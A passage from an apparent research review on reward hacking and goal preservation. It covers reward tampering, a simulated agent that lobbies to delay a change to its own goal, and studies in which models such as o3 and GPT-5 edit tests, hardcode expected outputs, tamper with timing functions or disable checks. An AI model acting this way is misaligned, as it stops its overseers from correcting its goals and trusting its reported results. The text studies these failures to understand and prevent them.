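The design doesn't close loopholes inside the function. If the robot knows about the waste rock, its current function still gives that plan 340 points and intended mining 120. Switching off the damage sensor also still scores 210 points if the function takes the sensor's log as its input. Everitt, Filan and colleagues note the same limit in their chess example. Their theorem shows that the agent won't change its utility function, but it doesn't rule out the agent altering the chess program to report wins it hasn't achieved.

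Even the protection against rewriting depends on assumptions, which Everitt and colleagues identify using causal diagrams. One is that the reward function is private, so that changing it affects the world only through the agent's own behaviour. Suppose the owners open their richest tunnel only to robots whose program contains a large damage penalty. The robot could then get more ore by rewriting its function, so the change would score well under its current function. A second assumption is that the reward function reveals nothing about how the world works. If the robot could learn something useful from the owners' reaction to a change, it might make the change for that reason. A third is that the reward depends only on the state of the world, and not on what the reward function will be later.

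### Resistance to repairs

The most serious objection to goal preservation is that it also preserves bad goals. Suppose the robot has been hauling waste rock and its owners decide to replace the scale with an instrument that measures ore content. A realistic robot foresees that after the replacement it will mine properly, which its current reward function scores at 120 points a shift instead of 340. It would therefore give up to 220 points a shift to prevent the replacement.

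*Corrigibility with Utility Preservation* (Holtman, 2020) simulated this kind of resistance. An agent is corrigible if it does not resist when authorised people change its goals. The simulated agent runs a car factory for 25 time steps and can build ten cars per step. It gets 2 points for each petrol car and 1 for each electric car. If nobody interferes, people decide after six steps that the factory should stop making petrol cars, and press a button that changes the reward for a petrol car to −2.

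The agent obeys the button, but in a step it can build one fewer petrol car and use the effort to lobby for a later press. It loses 2 points by lobbying but gains 10 for each step of delay, because ten petrol cars earn 10 points more than ten electric ones. The agent lobbied whenever it had any power to do so. When one act of lobbying could delay the press by 1.5 steps or more, the people never got to press the button.

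Designers could avoid this by making the agent indifferent to the correction. Holtman found that the lobbying stopped when an electric car earned exactly 2 points after the press, because the agent then earned as much after the correction as before it. At 2.5 points, the agent lobbied for an earlier press. Designers can't be expected to guess the right figure in advance, so Holtman's safety layer makes the agent calculate the compensation itself when the button is pressed. He proves that this works in a large set of simulated worlds, but not in worlds with forces hostile enough to break the safety layer.

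Everitt and colleagues describe a simpler remedy, in which the agent plans as if its current reward function would control all its later actions. The waste-hauling robot would then expect the same score with or without the repair, so it would have no reason to block it. In the rocks-and-diamonds grid, such an agent accepts the user's correction and collects diamonds. However, this design deliberately makes the agent ignore future changes to its reward function when it plans, as the ignorant agent does, so it also has no reason to protect that function from accidents.

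A third design lets the robot anticipate corrections. It maximises the reward function that its owners would have installed if it had followed some fixed, harmless routine, such as waiting outside the mine office. If it can predict that they would have switched from rewarding weight to rewarding ore content, it will bring up ore straight away. The robot gains nothing by blocking the actual correction, because its goal depends on the hypothetical one. Everitt and colleagues warn that the robot may ignore a real correction if it believes the owners would not have made it in the hypothetical case.

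### Reward as a cause of behaviour

All of these agents have an explicit function that they try to maximise. In *Reward is not the optimization target*, Turner (2022) argues that agents trained by reinforcement learning generally won't have their reward as a goal. He calls an agent a reward optimizer if it reliably prefers reward without the completed task to the completed task without reward. An example is someone who would choose the pleasure of pizza over the pizza itself.

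Turner's argument starts from what reward does during training. He later limited it to model-free policy-gradient methods, which adjust a policy directly and don't plan with a learned model of the world. REINFORCE, one of the simplest, changes the policy's adjustable numbers θ after an action a in state s by

$$\Delta\theta = \alpha\,R\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a\mid s)$$

where α sets the size of the step. The gradient is the direction that makes the action more likely, and the reward R determines how far the update goes in that direction. Nothing in this formula requires the policy to represent R, let alone to value it.

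Turner imagines a robot whose trainer presses a button each time it puts rubbish in a bin. Each press strengthens whatever led to the success, such as recognising rubbish and reaching for it. Later the robot learns that the button strengthens its behaviour. Turner sees no reason for it to seize the button, since training has reinforced thoughts about rubbish, not about the button.

Training selects for agents that get a lot of reward, but Turner argues that this need not eventually produce agents that pursue reward, because training selects just as strongly for anything that always accompanies reward. If an agent gets reward only for reaching a goal, and the goal is the only red object in its world, then training equally favours agents that seek reward, agents that seek the goal and agents that seek red things. Similarly, evolution selected people for passing on their genes, yet most people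 don't make that their overriding aim.

Some learning algorithms provably find the policy with the highest reward, but the proofs assume that the agent explores enough to discover it. A real robot that tried every possible action would soon destroy itself. The effect of exploration is easy to calculate in a simple case. Suppose the mining robot picks one of a few options per shift, and the policy stores one adjustable preference for each. On average, REINFORCE changes the preference for option a in proportion to

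$$\pi(a)\,\big[R(a)-\bar R\big]$$

where π(a) is how often the robot chooses it and $\bar R$ is the robot's average reward. Suppose intended mining earns 120 points and writing in the record always earns 1,000. If the robot never tries the record, training never pushes it in that direction. If it tries the record once in 10,000 shifts, the push is about 0.09, and at one shift in ten it is about 79. Tampering therefore reinforces itself once it has begun, even though the robot had no interest in reward at the start.

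Turner advises keeping the button away from the robot until it can foresee what pressing it would do. He expects that a robot that cares about clearing rubbish will then choose not to press it, because pressing it would turn the robot into one that no longer does. This is goal preservation again, applied to a goal that came from training. It has the same weakness, and Turner quotes the researcher Quintin Pope's remark that the robot might take control of the button anyway, to stop people from using it to change its values.

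Language models pose a harder problem for the argument, because they are trained on a great deal of text about rewards and reward-seeking AI before reinforcement learning begins. They may therefore already have thoughts about reward that reinforcement learning could strengthen. In 2022 Turner wrote that he had not yet analysed this case. He has since accepted the point and considers reward-seeking more likely than he did, though he still doesn't expect ordinary training to produce it. He also acknowledged that a varied curriculum could favour reward-seeking. An agent that solves mazes and writes sonnets uses its maze skills only in mazes, but the thought "this will earn reward" could help with both tasks.

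The argument concerns reward that an agent seeks for its own sake, so it gives little reason to expect that agents won't game their reward functions. If the mining robot happens to earn points for hauling waste rock during training, the updates will make it more inclined to haul waste rock. The owners will be no better off, even though the robot doesn't care about points.

### The reward button

In *Reward button alignment*, Byrnes describes conditions under which an agent would come to want its reward button pressed. He considers agents that plan using a learned model of the world and a learned value function, which estimates how good each situation is. He thinks a future AI that works like the human brain would be this kind of agent.

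If people connect the reward to a button on the wall, Byrnes expects the agent to become attached to the button much as a person becomes addicted to a drug. For this to happen, the agent must see and experience a few presses, not just be told about the button, and it must already understand the world fairly well. Other sources of reward, such as a built-in curiosity drive, must be weak or absent. A visible press then comes immediately before every reward, so the learning algorithm gives presses a high value and the planner starts searching for ways to cause them. This needn't take millions of trials, just as a person can plan a complicated journey back to a restaurant after one delicious meal there.

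Such an agent could be useful for a while if people promised to press the button in return for work and kept their promises. But Byrnes calls the plan terrible, because once the agent could seize the button or manipulate the people who press it, doing so would serve its goal better than working. It would also have reason to get rid of anyone who might interfere.

A commenter objected that people with addictions often want to stop wanting the drug, so a clever agent might treat its craving as foreign and remove it. Byrnes replied that people have many other desires that compete with the drug, whereas his scenario removes the competing drives first. That answers the objection for his scenario, but it also means the conclusion is less certain for an agent with other strong goals, which is the sort of agent Turner expects.

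Turner and Byrnes both describe a person pressing a button, but they disagree about what the agent learns from it. The mining robot would be closer to Byrnes's case if it planned with a value function and its owners rewarded it by pressing a button in front of its camera. If the reward arrived without any visible sign while the robot was cutting ore, it would more likely learn to value the cutting itself. Byrnes discusses hiding the button for this reason, but he still doesn't consider the result safe, because he expects an agent that finds sending good emails satisfying, for example, to try to gain power as well.

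### Would an intelligent agent correct its own goal?

Loosemore (2014) is more optimistic. In *The Maverick Nanny with a Dopamine Drip*, he criticises a scenario in which an AI programmed to maximise human pleasure forces everybody onto a drip of dopamine, a chemical involved in the brain's response to reward. He argues that an AI intelligent enough to do this would also recognise that it wasn't what its programmers meant. He expects the AI to find the contradiction in its design and "spontaneously self-modify to make itself safe".

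Loosemore argues that a capable reasoner knows it can be wrong. It knows that its concepts are vague, that new information can overturn old conclusions, that its probabilities contain errors and that it has to cut its searches short. When the programmers tell it that the dopamine plan results from a design error, it has every reason to believe them. To carry on, it would have to treat its own conclusions as beyond question, an assumption he calls the Doctrine of Logical Infallibility. He thinks no coherent intelligence could hold that assumption while knowing how fallible it is.

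Loosemore's critics reply that the AI need not be mistaken about anything. A commenter in the online discussion *Is the Doctrine of Logical Infallibility Taken Seriously?* explains the position of Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the theorists Loosemore attacks. On this view, the AI understands the protests and correctly concludes that its programmers consider its goal a mistake. It continues because nobody programmed it to do what its programmers meant.

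The mining robot may know for certain that its owners want ore and will be angry about the waste rock. That knowledge improves its predictions, but its reward function has no term for what the owners intended. More evidence would not correct the score of 340 for waste rock, because that score is not a factual error. A realistic robot also would not rewrite the function to match the owners' purpose, because its current function scores the resulting behaviour at 120, lower than the 340 for waste rock. The goal-preservation argument therefore implies that such an agent would refuse the change that Loosemore expects it to make.

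Loosemore gives a better answer when he discusses checking code, a separate part of the program that compares the AI's goals with what the programmers say they intended. Yudkowsky thought this an extremely good idea but warned that the check could fail in the same way as the goal. If the AI must maximise its programmers' satisfaction with the code, it might rewire their brains so that they approve. Loosemore asks why an AI that has to consult its programmers before acting would rewire their brains without consulting them first. This is a fair objection if the check is a rule that blocks any action until the programmers approve it. But then the safeguard comes from the designers rather than from intelligence alone, and they must have written it correctly before the AI was capable enough to help them.

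The inverse-reward-design robot does act on its understanding of its designer's purpose, but only because Hadfield-Menell and colleagues built that aim into its planning.

Loosemore's claim is also narrower than it looks. In *Debunking Fallacies in the Theory of AI Motivation*, an online version of the essay, he expects the AI to make itself only "less unstable, and (probably) safer". In the discussion of that version, he explained that the self-correction belongs to a design he calls swarm relaxation, which he said he had not described in enough detail. In such a system, behaviour comes from a very large number of weak constraints that settle into balance, so no single goal statement can override everything else. He counts the world's population of about seven billion people as working examples of such systems.

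People are an awkward example for him, though, because someone who learns that evolution selected human beings for leaving descendants doesn't usually resolve to have as many children as possible. If people work by swarm relaxation, then a swarm system can also understand the process that shaped it without adopting that process's standard as a goal. The design might still make an agent less single-minded. A robot with many weak constraints could drop the waste-rock plan because it conflicted with enough of them, but only if its owners' wishes were among those constraints.

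### Predictions for an agent that sees its scorer

Suppose the owners now let the mining robot read its scoring program, which reveals the waste-rock loophole. Later they also give it permission to edit the program. The table applies each argument to the robot, assuming it had been mining properly until then.

| Account of the agent | After it can read the program | After it can also edit the program |
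|---|---|---|
| It plans with its current reward function | Switches to waste rock at once | Leaves the function alone, but may obstruct its owners' repairs |
| Training gave it an inclination to cut ore (Turner) | Goes on cutting ore | Goes on cutting ore |
| It values a visible sign of reward (Byrnes) | Uses whatever brings the sign more often | Edits the program if that brings the sign more often |
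| It corrects goals that conflict with their purpose (Loosemore) | Recognises the flaw and keeps mining ore | Repairs the program |
| It understands the purpose but has no motive to serve it (Loosemore's critics) | Recognises the flaw and hauls waste rock | Leaves the flaw in place |

A switch to waste rock would count against Loosemore's account and the prediction drawn from Turner's, but it wouldn't show whether the robot wanted reward for its own sake. Editing the program to give more reward for the same work would be better evidence that it did, because a robot that judges plans by its current reward function gains nothing from such an edit. If the robot kept mining ore, the owners would also need to check that it had understood the program, since a robot that missed the loophole would behave the same way as one that didn't want to use it.

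## Are complex reward functions exploited more than simple ones?

The arguments so far do not settle whether agents exploit rewards with many terms more than rewards with few. Experimental results since 2022 have been mixed.

### Nine flawed rewards

Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) made an early attempt to study reward hacking systematically in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*. They used four simulated tasks: controlling self-driving cars in traffic, setting pandemic restrictions, dosing insulin and playing the Atari game Riverraid. They wrote a true reward for each task and nine flawed proxies in all. They then trained agents with neural networks of different sizes on the proxies and scored the agents' behaviour by the true reward.

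The proxies contained three kinds of error. Suppose the true reward in traffic combines commuting time with acceleration, which increases carbon emissions. Designers can get the weights wrong, for example by penalising acceleration too little. They can choose the wrong measure, such as average speed instead of commuting time. Or they can measure too small an area, such as the motorway without the local streets, so the agent pushes congestion onto those streets.

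| Error in the proxy | Proxies tested | True reward fell | Fell suddenly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong weights | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| Wrong measure | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| Too small an area | 1 | 1 | 1 |

In one traffic task, the proxy was average speed. Agents with small networks let cars merge onto the motorway, which slowed the other traffic slightly. Agents with larger networks blocked the ramp, as agents also did in Laidlaw and colleagues' later traffic experiment. The behaviour changed abruptly at a certain network size, so designers who had tested the reward only on smaller agents would have had little warning.

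Two proxy errors can be compared in the pandemic task, where the true reward balanced public health, the economy and the political cost of restrictions. A proxy that included all three but gave health too little weight did not lead to reward hacking, but one that left out political cost did. With the second proxy, larger agents imposed restrictions before hospitals filled up, which kept both illness and the average severity of restrictions low but had a high political cost.

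The insulin proxy was also incomplete, covering medical risk but not the price of treatment. Larger agents reduced the risk of dangerously low blood sugar by giving more insulin. At $0.32 for a unit of insulin and $1,350 for an emergency visit, their treatment cost more overall.

An extra term would have addressed both omissions, which supports using longer reward functions. But Pan and colleagues picked the nine proxies themselves, so the same failure rate, five out of nine, shouldn't be expected elsewhere. The weighting errors may also have been milder than the others. A proxy that looks harmless may still fail under more optimisation pressure. One Riverraid proxy with a wrong weight did no harm when they enlarged the network, but the true reward eventually fell when they trained an agent on it for longer.

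### A simple check that accepts the wrong answer

In *LLMs Gaming Verifiers*, Helff, Delfosse and colleagues (2026) studied a reward that consists of one correctness check. Each puzzle describes some trains and their cars, and tells a language model which trains go east and which go west. The model has to write a general rule, such as "a train goes east if it carries a red car". A program then checks whether the rule gives every train the right direction.

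A model can pass this check by listing the eastbound trains by name instead of finding a rule. Some answers disguised the list as a rule that named individual cars. Helff and colleagues therefore tested each answer again after renaming the trains and cars, which breaks answers that depend on names but not real rules, such as one about red cars.

On 1,000 puzzles, GPT-5 nano, a small OpenAI model, produced 368 of these shortcuts. GPT-5 mini produced just over 80 at its highest reasoning setting, and the full GPT-5 produced four. Models trained without reinforcement learning on automatically checked answers produced none, although Helff and colleagues had to assume how OpenAI trained its models.

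More than 90 percent of the shortcuts came from the harder half of the puzzles. The check worked the same way for easy and hard puzzles, so a more complex reward can't explain the difference. The reward was harder to earn honestly on the hard puzzles. However, GPT-5 nano accounts for almost three quarters of all the shortcuts, so this trend depends heavily on one model.

Helff and colleagues also trained two copies of Olmo 3, an open model with 7 billion parameters, for about 500 steps each. One copy earned its reward from the original check and the other from the check with renaming. After about 250 steps, the copy with the original check began to earn reward for answers that failed after renaming. By the end, reward from such answers came to about 3.5 points out of a possible 10, while it stayed near zero in the other copy.

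Only the check differed between the two runs, so this is good evidence that a loose check can cause the shortcuts, though it comes from one kind of puzzle and one fairly small model. Both rewards had the same target, and the second was better at detecting it. The loose check was easy to satisfy with a list, although DeepSeek had described rule-based checks as resistant to manipulation.

### Larger programs

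Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026), in *SpecBench*, tested what happens when the task itself grows. They asked coding agents to build 30 programs from written specifications, ranging from a parser of about 1,500 lines to an operating system kernel of about 110,000. The agents had a set of visible tests, most of which checked one feature at a time. The researchers then ran hidden tests that used several features together, as a real user would. The specifications already required these combinations, so a correct program would pass both sets. The measure of reward hacking is

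$$\Delta = \text{share of visible tests passed} - \text{share of hidden tests passed}$$

The agents passed nearly all the visible tests in most settings, but the gap grew with the size of the program. Zhao and colleagues found that the 90th-percentile gap, which only a tenth of runs exceed, rose by about 27 percentage points for every tenfold increase in the length of the reference program. The largest gap was 21 points for programs under 10,000 lines and 100 points for programs over 25,000. However, length accounts for only about a fifth of the variation.

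The number of visible tests hardly changed with the size of the program. The shortest group of tasks averaged 53 tests for 5,100 lines, or one test for roughly every 100 lines. The longest group averaged 54 tests for 45,600 lines, or one for roughly every 840. The study therefore can't separate the effect of a larger task from the effect of thinner testing. Similarly, in Wang and Huang's model, coverage falls when the number of things to check grows faster than the number of checks.

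A gap between visible and hidden test scores doesn't always mean that an agent exploited the tests. One agent built a database program with separate code for each type of command. The program passed every visible test but only 35 percent of the hidden ones, because the parts did not work together. Zhao and colleagues count this as reward hacking but say the agent did not do it deliberately. An honest programmer with limited skill could leave the same gap, and weaker models had larger gaps on average.

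Deliberate exploits were rare. The clearest one came from Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, which had to write a compiler for the programming language C. Codex wrote a real compiler that passed 53 percent of the visible tests and 43 percent of the hidden ones. Later in the same run, it worked out the correct outputs for the visible tests in advance and stored them in a 2,900-line table. This version passed 97 percent of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones. The search procedure kept the table because it scored higher.

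Zhao and colleagues then made the score more thorough by adding visible tests that combined features, while leaving the hidden tests unchanged. The gap for the database program fell from 35 points to 9, but the gap for the C compiler grew by 25 points, and the gaps for several other programs barely changed. They suggest that extra tests help when an agent can do the work but has had no signal to do it, and can widen the gap when the combinations are too hard for the agent.

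### Long lists of criteria

Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, blame reward hacking partly on compression. Designers squeeze many human aims into one simple score, so a valid proof and an invented one may earn the same reward. A rubric looks like a natural remedy because it lists the aims separately. For each question, a second language model acts as judge and decides which criteria the answer meets. The reward is the weighted share of criteria met:

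$$R = \frac{\sum_k w_k s_k}{\sum_k w_k}$$

Here $w_k$ is the weight of criterion k, and $s_k$ is 1 if the judge thinks the answer meets it and 0 otherwise.

In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained a language model on medical and science questions. A sample of their rubrics averaged about 26 criteria per question. A weaker judge graded the answers in some training runs and a stronger one in others, and a panel of three leading models graded the answers again.

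Many of the points the weaker judge awarded were undeserved. At regular intervals, the researchers looked at the criteria the judge had newly marked as met. On medical questions, the whole panel rejected 39 percent of these at the start of training and 65 percent by the end. With the stronger judge, the rejection rate stayed between 15 and 21 percent.

The judges made three kinds of mistakes about equally often. They accepted answers that met only part of a criterion, credited claims that an answer only implied, or accepted a related topic in place of the exact point. A criterion with two requirements, such as stating a drug's dose and its side effects, is therefore easy to exploit.

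The stronger judge did not solve the whole problem. When the panel compared medical answers using the rubric, it preferred the trained model to the original on 85.8 percent of questions, but without the rubric it preferred the original on 78.4 percent. The trained model's answers were more complete but less accurate, less relevant and much less concise.

Mahmoud and colleagues suspect the content of the rubrics is responsible. About 90 percent of the weight was on things an answer should contain, and less than 9 percent on correctness and things to avoid. A model can satisfy most of such a rubric by writing more, so 26 criteria that all reward extra content may protect against errors no better than one. The researchers did not test whether criteria against errors would have helped, and they trained only once in each setting.

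Yang, Guo and colleagues (*Rubric Dropout*, 2026) came closer to varying the number of terms. At each training step, they left a random part of every rubric out of the reward, always keeping at least three criteria. A stronger judge graded the model on separate medical and science benchmarks. When the model was trained with the full rubric, its medical score rose to 31.2 percent and then declined, while the training judge's score kept rising. The table gives the stronger judge's average scores over the last third of training for a model with 8 billion parameters.

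| Criteria left out at each step | Medical score (%) | Science score (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 28.2 | 50.4 |
| About 30% | 29.2 | 56.8 |
| About 50% | 30.1 | 57.4 |
| About 60% | 27.7 | not reported |

Shorter rubrics did better up to a point, but this isn't clear evidence for short rewards, because every criterion still counted at some steps during training. Yang and colleagues think the benefit comes from unpredictability. If the rubric always rewards answers for being "well-organized", the model can open every answer with a list of bullet points. If that criterion applies only at some steps, the trick earns reward less reliably. A method that put more weight on the criteria that best separated the model's answers scored 27.0 on the medical benchmark, worse than the unchanged rubric. These comparisons rest on one run per condition.

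Adding a bad term to a reward function can do clear harm. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) supplemented a rubric reward with a bonus of 0.5 for one of four features that the task didn't call for: certain words, phrases of blessing, a particular format or praise for the answer itself. They tried each bonus on two sets of questions. In six of the eight cases, the model learned to collect the bonus while the quality of its answers stalled or fell. On a health benchmark, the model trained with the self-praise bonus scored 36.1, compared with 47.4 for a model trained without a bonus.

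The model discovered the first bonus at step 68 and the last at step 478. It tended to find a bonus earlier when the rewarded feature appeared about as often in good answers as in bad ones, and later when the feature appeared mostly in bad answers. A bad term may therefore be most dangerous when it looks compatible with good work. Wang and colleagues chose these terms because they were bad, so the experiment doesn't show how often designers add such terms by accident.

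DeepSeek's language-consistency term, by contrast, did what it was added to do at only a small cost.

### Limits instead of penalties

Rubrics allow the same kind of unwanted trade-off that Knox and colleagues found in driving rewards. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) describes how an answer can miss a critical criterion and make up the lost reward by meeting easier ones. Suppose a rubric gives 3 points for telling a patient to call an ambulance and 1 point for each of seven minor details. An answer that includes all the details but doesn't mention the ambulance earns 7 points out of 10, while one that mentions the ambulance and three details earns 6. Designers can prevent some of these trade-offs by grouping criteria and awarding the group's points only if the answer meets every criterion in it.

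They can also take a term out of the sum and turn it into a limit. The agent then looks for the policy with the highest reward among those that keep a cost, such as damage, below some level d:

$$\max_\pi J_R(\pi) \quad\text{subject to}\quad J_C(\pi) \le d$$

Here $J_R$ is the policy's expected reward and $J_C$ its expected cost.

Osei explores this idea for the cleaning robot that hid dirt under rugs, using a penalty instead of a limit. The robot lost 2 points whenever it covered dirt, and another 2 if it was still carrying dirt when time ran out. Covering dirt raised the proxy by only 1 point, so it now lowered the robot's total reward. The robot trained with these penalties covered no dirt. It delivered two of the four units and was still carrying another at the end, whereas the earlier robot had delivered none.

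The penalty may not account for all of this improvement. Osei also gave the robot recorded examples of proper cleaning, which made up half of each batch of training data, and 800 practice runs instead of 500. Both robots finished with a proxy score of 23, so the proxy alone would not have shown the improvement.

The hard limit appears only in a proof. If something stops the robot from covering or abandoning more than K units of dirt in a run, then

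$$\text{true reward} \ge \text{gain in proxy reward} - K$$

With K set to zero, all the dirt that disappears from the sensor's count must have gone into the bin. This works because the limit applies to every way of raising the proxy without cleaning, which is possible in such a small world. However, the guarantee doesn't make the robot do anything, since a robot that stands still satisfies it with zero on both sides.

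The mining robot's owners could treat damage the same way, by dropping the 50-point penalty and requiring that logged damage events average no more than 0.5 per shift. The reward would then be 10 points per tonne minus 1 point per kilowatt-hour.

| Behaviour | Logged damage events | Within the limit? | Remaining reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intended mining | 0.4 | Yes | 140 |
| Hauling waste rock over the scale | 0.2 | Yes | 350 |
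| Reckless mining | 3 | No | 210 |
| Reckless mining, damage sensor off | 0 | Yes | 210 |
| Standing still | 0 | Yes | 0 |

The limit rules out reckless mining whatever the ore is worth. Under the penalty, reckless mining would score higher than intended mining if the owners raised the reward above 16 points per tonne. The limit also avoids making standing still better than intended mining, as the 500-point penalty did.

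But the owners still have to choose a sensible limit. If they allowed no damage, even intended mining would break the rule, and the robot could earn points only by switching off the sensor. With the limit at 0.5, the robot still gains by switching off the sensor, and it still earns the most from waste rock. A limit removes the need to weigh damage against ore, but it depends on the same sensor as the penalty did.

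### Three kinds of complexity, and a missing experiment

These results don't show that rewards with many terms are generally exploited more or less than simple ones. Pan and colleagues' pandemic and insulin agents did harm in areas that the reward left out, so more terms could have helped. But the bonus experiment shows that one bad term can spoil a reward that otherwise works. What a new term covers seems to matter more than how many terms the reward already has.

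The evidence is stronger for terms that are hard to judge. In two of the experiments, a more accurate check reduced exploitation. Mahmoud and colleagues' weaker judge gave about seven times as many undeserved credits as the stronger one, and renaming the trains removed the advantage of listing them. More thorough checking didn't always help, though. The visible tests that Zhao and colleagues added narrowed the gap for one program and widened it for another. A term with a short formula can still be exploited, as the original train check was.

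Exploitation also increased with task complexity in both the train puzzles and the larger programs. This is the most consistent pattern in these experiments, but it has more than one possible cause. Agents are less likely to solve harder tasks honestly, and the larger programs had fewer tests per line. The coding agents could also read the visible tests, which may have made the tests easier to exploit.

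None of these studies varied only the number of terms. An experiment that did so would keep the task, the model and the amount of training the same. Rubrics would make this practical, because researchers could take questions with 24 criteria each and train copies of the same model on 3, 6, 12 or all 24 of them. Each copy would keep the same selection throughout training, whereas Yang and colleagues drew a new selection at every step.

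The researchers would need to test several random selections of criteria at each rubric length, because otherwise the effect of leaving out one important criterion could be mistaken for an effect of length. They would also need to keep the judge and the scale of the reward the same. People who had not seen the rubric could then grade the answers. If longer rubrics are safer, those grades should rise with the number of criteria. If each new criterion mainly adds a loophole, the grades should peak at a short rubric and then fall. Repeating the comparison with more training would show whether the best length depends on how strongly the model optimises its reward.

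## Do agents exploit a score more when they can see how it is computed?

The agents in the theoretical arguments could read or rewrite their own reward functions. Today's agents are mostly language models that open files, run commands and submit results on a computer. They usually can't inspect their own weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts, because the weights are stored on other machines. But the program that scores their work is often in their working folder. Most of the evidence about agents that can inspect their own design therefore comes from agents that can inspect that program.

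Experiments often let the agent both read and change the scorer, which makes it hard to separate the effects of the two kinds of access.

### METR's two sets of tasks

METR reported in 2025 that o3 hacked its score in 30.4 percent of runs on RE-Bench, a set of open-ended problems in machine-learning research. On HCAST, a larger and more varied set of software tasks, the rate was 0.7 percent. METR thought this was probably because o3 could see the whole scoring function in the RE-Bench tasks, but added that other differences between the two sets might explain the gap.

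RE-Bench and HCAST tasks differ greatly. RE-Bench tasks ask for the best score the agent can reach, such as the shortest running time, and the agent can check its score as it works. Many HCAST tasks have a right answer, and an agent that has found it can't raise its score further. The average hacking rate also depends on which tasks are in the set, since o3 hacked in every run of one RE-Bench task.

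The comparison didn't isolate the effect of read access either, because o3 could also change the environment where the scorer ran. One of its tricks, tampering with the function that measures time, depended on that ability. The 43-fold difference fits the idea that visible scoring code encourages hacking, but it doesn't measure the effect of visibility alone.

After o3 had cheated on one task, METR asked it ten times whether its behaviour matched the user's intentions, and it answered no every time. This counts somewhat against Loosemore's claim that an intelligent system would correct itself once it recognised the conflict, and is closer to what his critics expected. But an answer given afterwards doesn't prove that the model considered the question while it was working.

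### Tests that contradict the task

A better comparison keeps the tasks the same and varies only the agent's access to the scoring. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) took programming tasks from two existing benchmarks and altered the tests so that no honest solution could pass. In one version, a single test requires a wrong answer, such as 3 where the correct count is 2. In the other, two tests require different answers to the same question. The models' instructions were to follow the written description of the task, and to stop and explain if a test contradicted it. A model that passed had therefore almost certainly cheated.

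On 349 bug-fixing tasks from real software, GPT-5 passed 76 percent of the versions with one wrong test and 54 percent of those with contradictory tests. On 103 shorter problems, it passed only 2.9 percent of the versions with one wrong test.

The models cheated in four ways:

- They edited the tests.
- They wrote code that recognised a particular test and returned whatever it demanded.
- They returned an object that counts as equal to anything.
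- They kept track of earlier calls, so that the same question could get a different answer the second time.

Only the first method requires write access to the tests. On the bug-fixing tasks with contradictory tests, that method accounted for more than 79 percent of the cheating by Claude models and by Qwen3-Coder, an open model. GPT-5 and o3 used each of the four methods in more than 14 percent of their cheats.

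Zhong and colleagues then restricted access to the tests on the bug-fixing tasks.

| Access to the tests | Successful cheating | Performance on the original, solvable tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Read and write | Frequent | Good |
| Read only | Less frequent, especially for Claude Opus 4.1 | Good |
| Hidden | Near zero | Worse |

Making the tests read-only reduced cheating most in models that had relied on editing them, but left the other three methods available. Hiding the tests removed nearly all the cheating, partly because a model can hardly aim for a wrong answer it has never seen. The drop therefore shows that the models lost the opportunity to cheat, but not that they became less inclined to.

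On the shorter problems, the models cheated even though they could only read the tests in their instructions and had no tools for editing files. When the instructions said only to follow the specification and leave the tests alone, GPT-5 and o3 still cheated on more than 85 percent of the problems with contradictory tests. When the instructions also told them to stop at a flawed test and not to tailor their code to it, GPT-5's rate fell to 1 percent and o3's to 33 percent.

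Wording mattered less on the bug-fixing tasks, where stricter instructions reduced GPT-5's cheating on contradictory tests only from 66 to 54 percent. Letting the model end the task by asking for a person to intervene reduced cheating more, from 54 to 9 percent for GPT-5 and from 49 to 12 percent for o3, although Claude Opus 4.1 changed much less. A model that can see how to cheat may still do what the user wants if the instructions make that an acceptable way to finish. Some of GPT-5's and o3's cheating seems to have come from pressure to hand in something that passed.

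### Write access that most models did not use

*Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) tested what happens when a model can edit the scorer during training. In the number game Countdown, the player combines given numbers to reach a target. For example, if the numbers are 3, 5 and 7 and the target is 22, one solution is 3 × 5 + 7. The model receives the puzzle in one file and the test in another, and it can edit both. It can solve the puzzle, replace the test with one that always reports success, or change the target to 15 and submit 3 + 5 + 7.

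The training reward depended almost entirely on whether the test passed, with a small bonus for correct formatting. Khalifa and colleagues separately checked each answer against the original puzzle, so they could count how often a model passed the test without solving the puzzle.

Of eight open models trained with reinforcement learning, only two learned to cheat. The other six got better at the puzzles, even though they could read and overwrite the test that scored them. Access to the scorer was not enough to make most of these models exploit it, at least with the amount of training they received.

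The result changed when the models were first trained on worked examples. Khalifa and colleagues collected about 16,000 solutions from o4-mini, an OpenAI model, and kept the 15,599 that passed the test. About 1.2 percent of these were cheats that o4-mini had produced without being asked to. After training on the full set, two models that had previously cheated little, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B, began to cheat within 100 steps of reinforcement learning and ended with cheating rates above 96 percent. Llama 3.1 8B still hardly cheated.

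This fits the calculation for REINFORCE, in which training can strengthen tampering only if the agent sometimes tries it. A few examples of cheating were enough to make a model try. When Khalifa and colleagues repeated the training without them, using Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the model almost never cheated and solved about 78 percent of the puzzles.

The examples also affected how the models cheated. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which had seen o4-mini's cheats, nearly always disabled the test. Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, which had discovered cheating by itself, left the test alone and changed the puzzle's target to match an expression it could calculate. Protecting only the test file would have stopped the 7B model's method but not the 3B model's.

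Khalifa and colleagues also gave the trained models ordinary programming problems, each with up to three visible tests and the rest hidden. The models copied expected answers from the visible tests into their code. Among solutions by Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct that passed the visible tests, the share that cheated rose from 3 percent before this training to 38 percent after it. A language model judged which solutions cheated, and its agreement with human reviewers was moderate to substantial. Khalifa and colleagues conclude that the models had learned a general tendency to exploit the score, not just one trick.

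The experiment didn't compare training on writable tests with training on read-only or hidden ones. Khalifa and colleagues say hiding the tests would block the method they studied, but leave open whether other methods would replace it.

### Knowledge without the scoring code

A model may know how its scorer works without seeing the code, because its training text can include documentation for common testing software. In *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*, Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026) gave four open models this kind of knowledge and then trained them with reinforcement learning on hard programming problems.

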